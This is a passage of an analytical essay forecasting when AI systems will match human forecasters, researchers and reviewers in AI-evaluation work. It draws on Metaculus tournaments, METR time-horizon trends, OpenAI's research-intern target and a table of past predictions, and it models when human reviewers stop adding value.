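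By early 2026 the professionals were barely ahead, although a straight line through the first four rounds would have put their lead at about 30 points. The early rounds were noisy, and Metaculus notes that the true lead could have been about 15 points throughout, but a steady lead would not have predicted the later drop either. A company whose reviewers have beaten its AI judge by the same margin for a year can't assume that they will still do so a year later.

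Neither of the 2026 results proves that the teams are equal. In the spring, the plausible range ran from a professional lead of almost five points to a bot lead of more than two. Nine of the ten professionals individually beat every bot that season, and four did in the summer. The number of bots also grew, to 173 in the spring and 274 in the summer, which gave Metaculus more candidates for its team of ten. So some of the improvement may have come from more people building bots as well as from better models.

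Other people's extrapolations were more accurate. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, people who extrapolated trends had long expected AI to overtake the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027. In July 2026, the team behind ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI with people who have exceptional forecasting records, announced that AI had probably reached parity. However, the team last collected human forecasts in 2024 and has extrapolated from them since. A claim of parity needs a current human score, which is expensive to maintain.

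Experts on the task were surprised too. In 2025, the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that the best models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he wrote that they were close. He has been working with an AI forecasting company, which gives him a better view of the field and a reason to be enthusiastic about it.

Forecasting questions resolve within months, so bot makers can find out what works. Much evaluation work lacks this feedback. Someone who judges whether a strange transcript reveals a dangerous tendency may never learn whether they were right, so a developer would struggle to improve an AI investigator on cases like that.

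### Task length

People most often extrapolate the trend in METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, according to METR (2026). Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

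METR published a new version with longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Drawing on The Information's coverage, Faisal (2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months.

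Even people who study this trend closely have underestimated it. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours. By March, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast had been much too conservative. A working week is about 40 hours, so the November result is near the top of her range. The measurements are rough, though, and the plausible range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours.

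Errors in the level of the time horizon have a limited effect on forecasts as long as the growth rate is right. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in human completion times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3, while the doubling time changed by less than 10% in each variation. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 shifts a forecast by only about four months.

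The growth rate is the bigger uncertainty. Starting from 40 hours in November 2026, a doubling time of 3.6 months gives a horizon of about 22 working weeks by March 2028, while the older doubling time of seven months gives less than six. Equal proportional increases in the horizon may also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

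Applying any of these numbers to evaluation work requires a further inference. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks are mostly software problems with clear success criteria, and the human times are those of a newcomer with little background on the project. A 50% success rate is also far too low for a job like approving an agent's commands.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google. Naam's reconstruction of the trend gives a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability for September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate and 177 times Google's, which implies internal estimates of about 12 and nine minutes, respectively.

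This is a useful warning, but the ratio probably exaggerates the difference. Naam inferred the 26.7 hours from a general index of model ability, not from METR's tests of the models. Real requests can also be impossible or too vague to fulfil, an objection Naam discusses. If 15% of requests are like that, a model has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, however short the tasks are.

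Separately from its time horizon measurements, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations. Its researchers scored the results and judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Epoch AI got a similar result when it gave six models 11 tasks from its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best models did well on coding and data analysis but fell short at designing informative experiments and interpreting results. Both organisations were judging whether AI could do their own staff's jobs, which may have made them strict. Each measured only once, so the results show that people were still ahead in autumn 2026 but not how fast the gap is closing. Repeating the same tests every six months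 would be more useful for planning than another extension of the time horizon.

### Targets and how they turned out

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was plausible that the company would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met the first goal. It defined the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026).

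OpenAI both set this target and judged whether it had met it. The definition also leaves a person in charge. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for each human workday, but people still set the priorities and judged the results, as OpenAI's *The work now within reach* explains. Agents rarely did high-level planning, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. An AI researcher that chose its own questions could presumably do much of the work of investigating models, so the March 2028 target is the closest OpenAI has come to giving a date for automating that work.

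The date could also move for reasons unrelated to AI's abilities. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules on the same weekend as the company's announcement.

Progress towards automated research at Anthropic is harder for outsiders to follow. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. Forecasters outside the company therefore have to take on trust much of what they assume about current progress.

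In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years. Ten years later, AI has changed radiologists' work but hasn't replaced them, according to an article summarised in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026).

| Prediction | Made | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI will make training radiologists unnecessary (Hinton) | 2016 | Hospitals still employ and train them |
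| Intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 (OpenAI) | October 2025 | Met on time, by OpenAI's account |
| AI researcher by March 2028 (OpenAI) | October 2025 | Not yet due |
| Time horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026 (Cotra) | January 2026 | Too low: about 40 hours by November |
| Automated red-teaming as good as the whole bug bounty by January 2027 (Anthropic) | February 2026 | Met about three months early, by Anthropic's account |

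Of the four recent predictions about ability, three came true on time or early and one isn't due yet. The prediction about replacing people failed. These are too few cases to establish a rule, especially as the companies chose goals they expected to reach. But there is a good reason to expect the two kinds of prediction to turn out differently.

### Why one date is not enough

Forecasting when AI will match humans requires a trend in AI performance and a current human score on the same tasks. Metaculus has both, JudgeBench has only the AI trend, and most evaluation jobs have neither.

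To forecast when people will stop adding value, we also need to know how much their mistakes overlap with the AI's. Suppose a person and an AI each estimate the same quantity, neither is biased, and someone combines their estimates with the best possible weights. The person improves the result for as long as:

AI's typical error > r × person's typical error

Here r is the correlation between the person's errors and the AI's. If r is 0.6, the person still helps until the AI's typical error falls to 60% of the person's. If the AI's error halves every year, that happens about nine months after the AI matches the person's accuracy. If r is 0.3, it takes about 21 months. So a developer that knows when its AI will match its reviewers, but not r, could still be wrong by a year about when those reviewers stop being useful.

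In practice the weights won't be ideal, because reviewers tend to defer to the AI. This problem would show up in repeated comparisons of the AI alone with the AI and reviewer together, but not in trends in model ability. There seems to be no published series of such comparisons for any of the eight jobs.

Withdrawal depends on organisations' decisions, so the best evidence is their behaviour, contracts and legal duties. Many Claude Code users stopped approving individual commands before Anthropic made its classifier the default. Meta, by contrast, planned to cut some teams by 60% and hand work to AI agents, then abandoned the plans, according to a report that AI Forecast Ledger also summarises. Mercor forecasts that contractors will receive a smaller share of its revenue by 2030. This is one of the few published predictions relevant to withdrawal, but it covers only one company's costs and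 is weak evidence about any particular job.

Red-teaming seems to be the only one of the eight jobs for which a leading developer has published a dated target for matching people, and that target covered only one kind of attack. There seem to be no published forecasts of when people will stop setting criteria, writing reference answers, checking automated graders or deciding whether to release a model, and no surveys that ask experts about these jobs separately. Forecasting sites could fill some of this gap by asking questions with clear answers, such as whether Anthropic or OpenAI will release a leading model before 2029 without any human expert having graded its answers on biological weapons.
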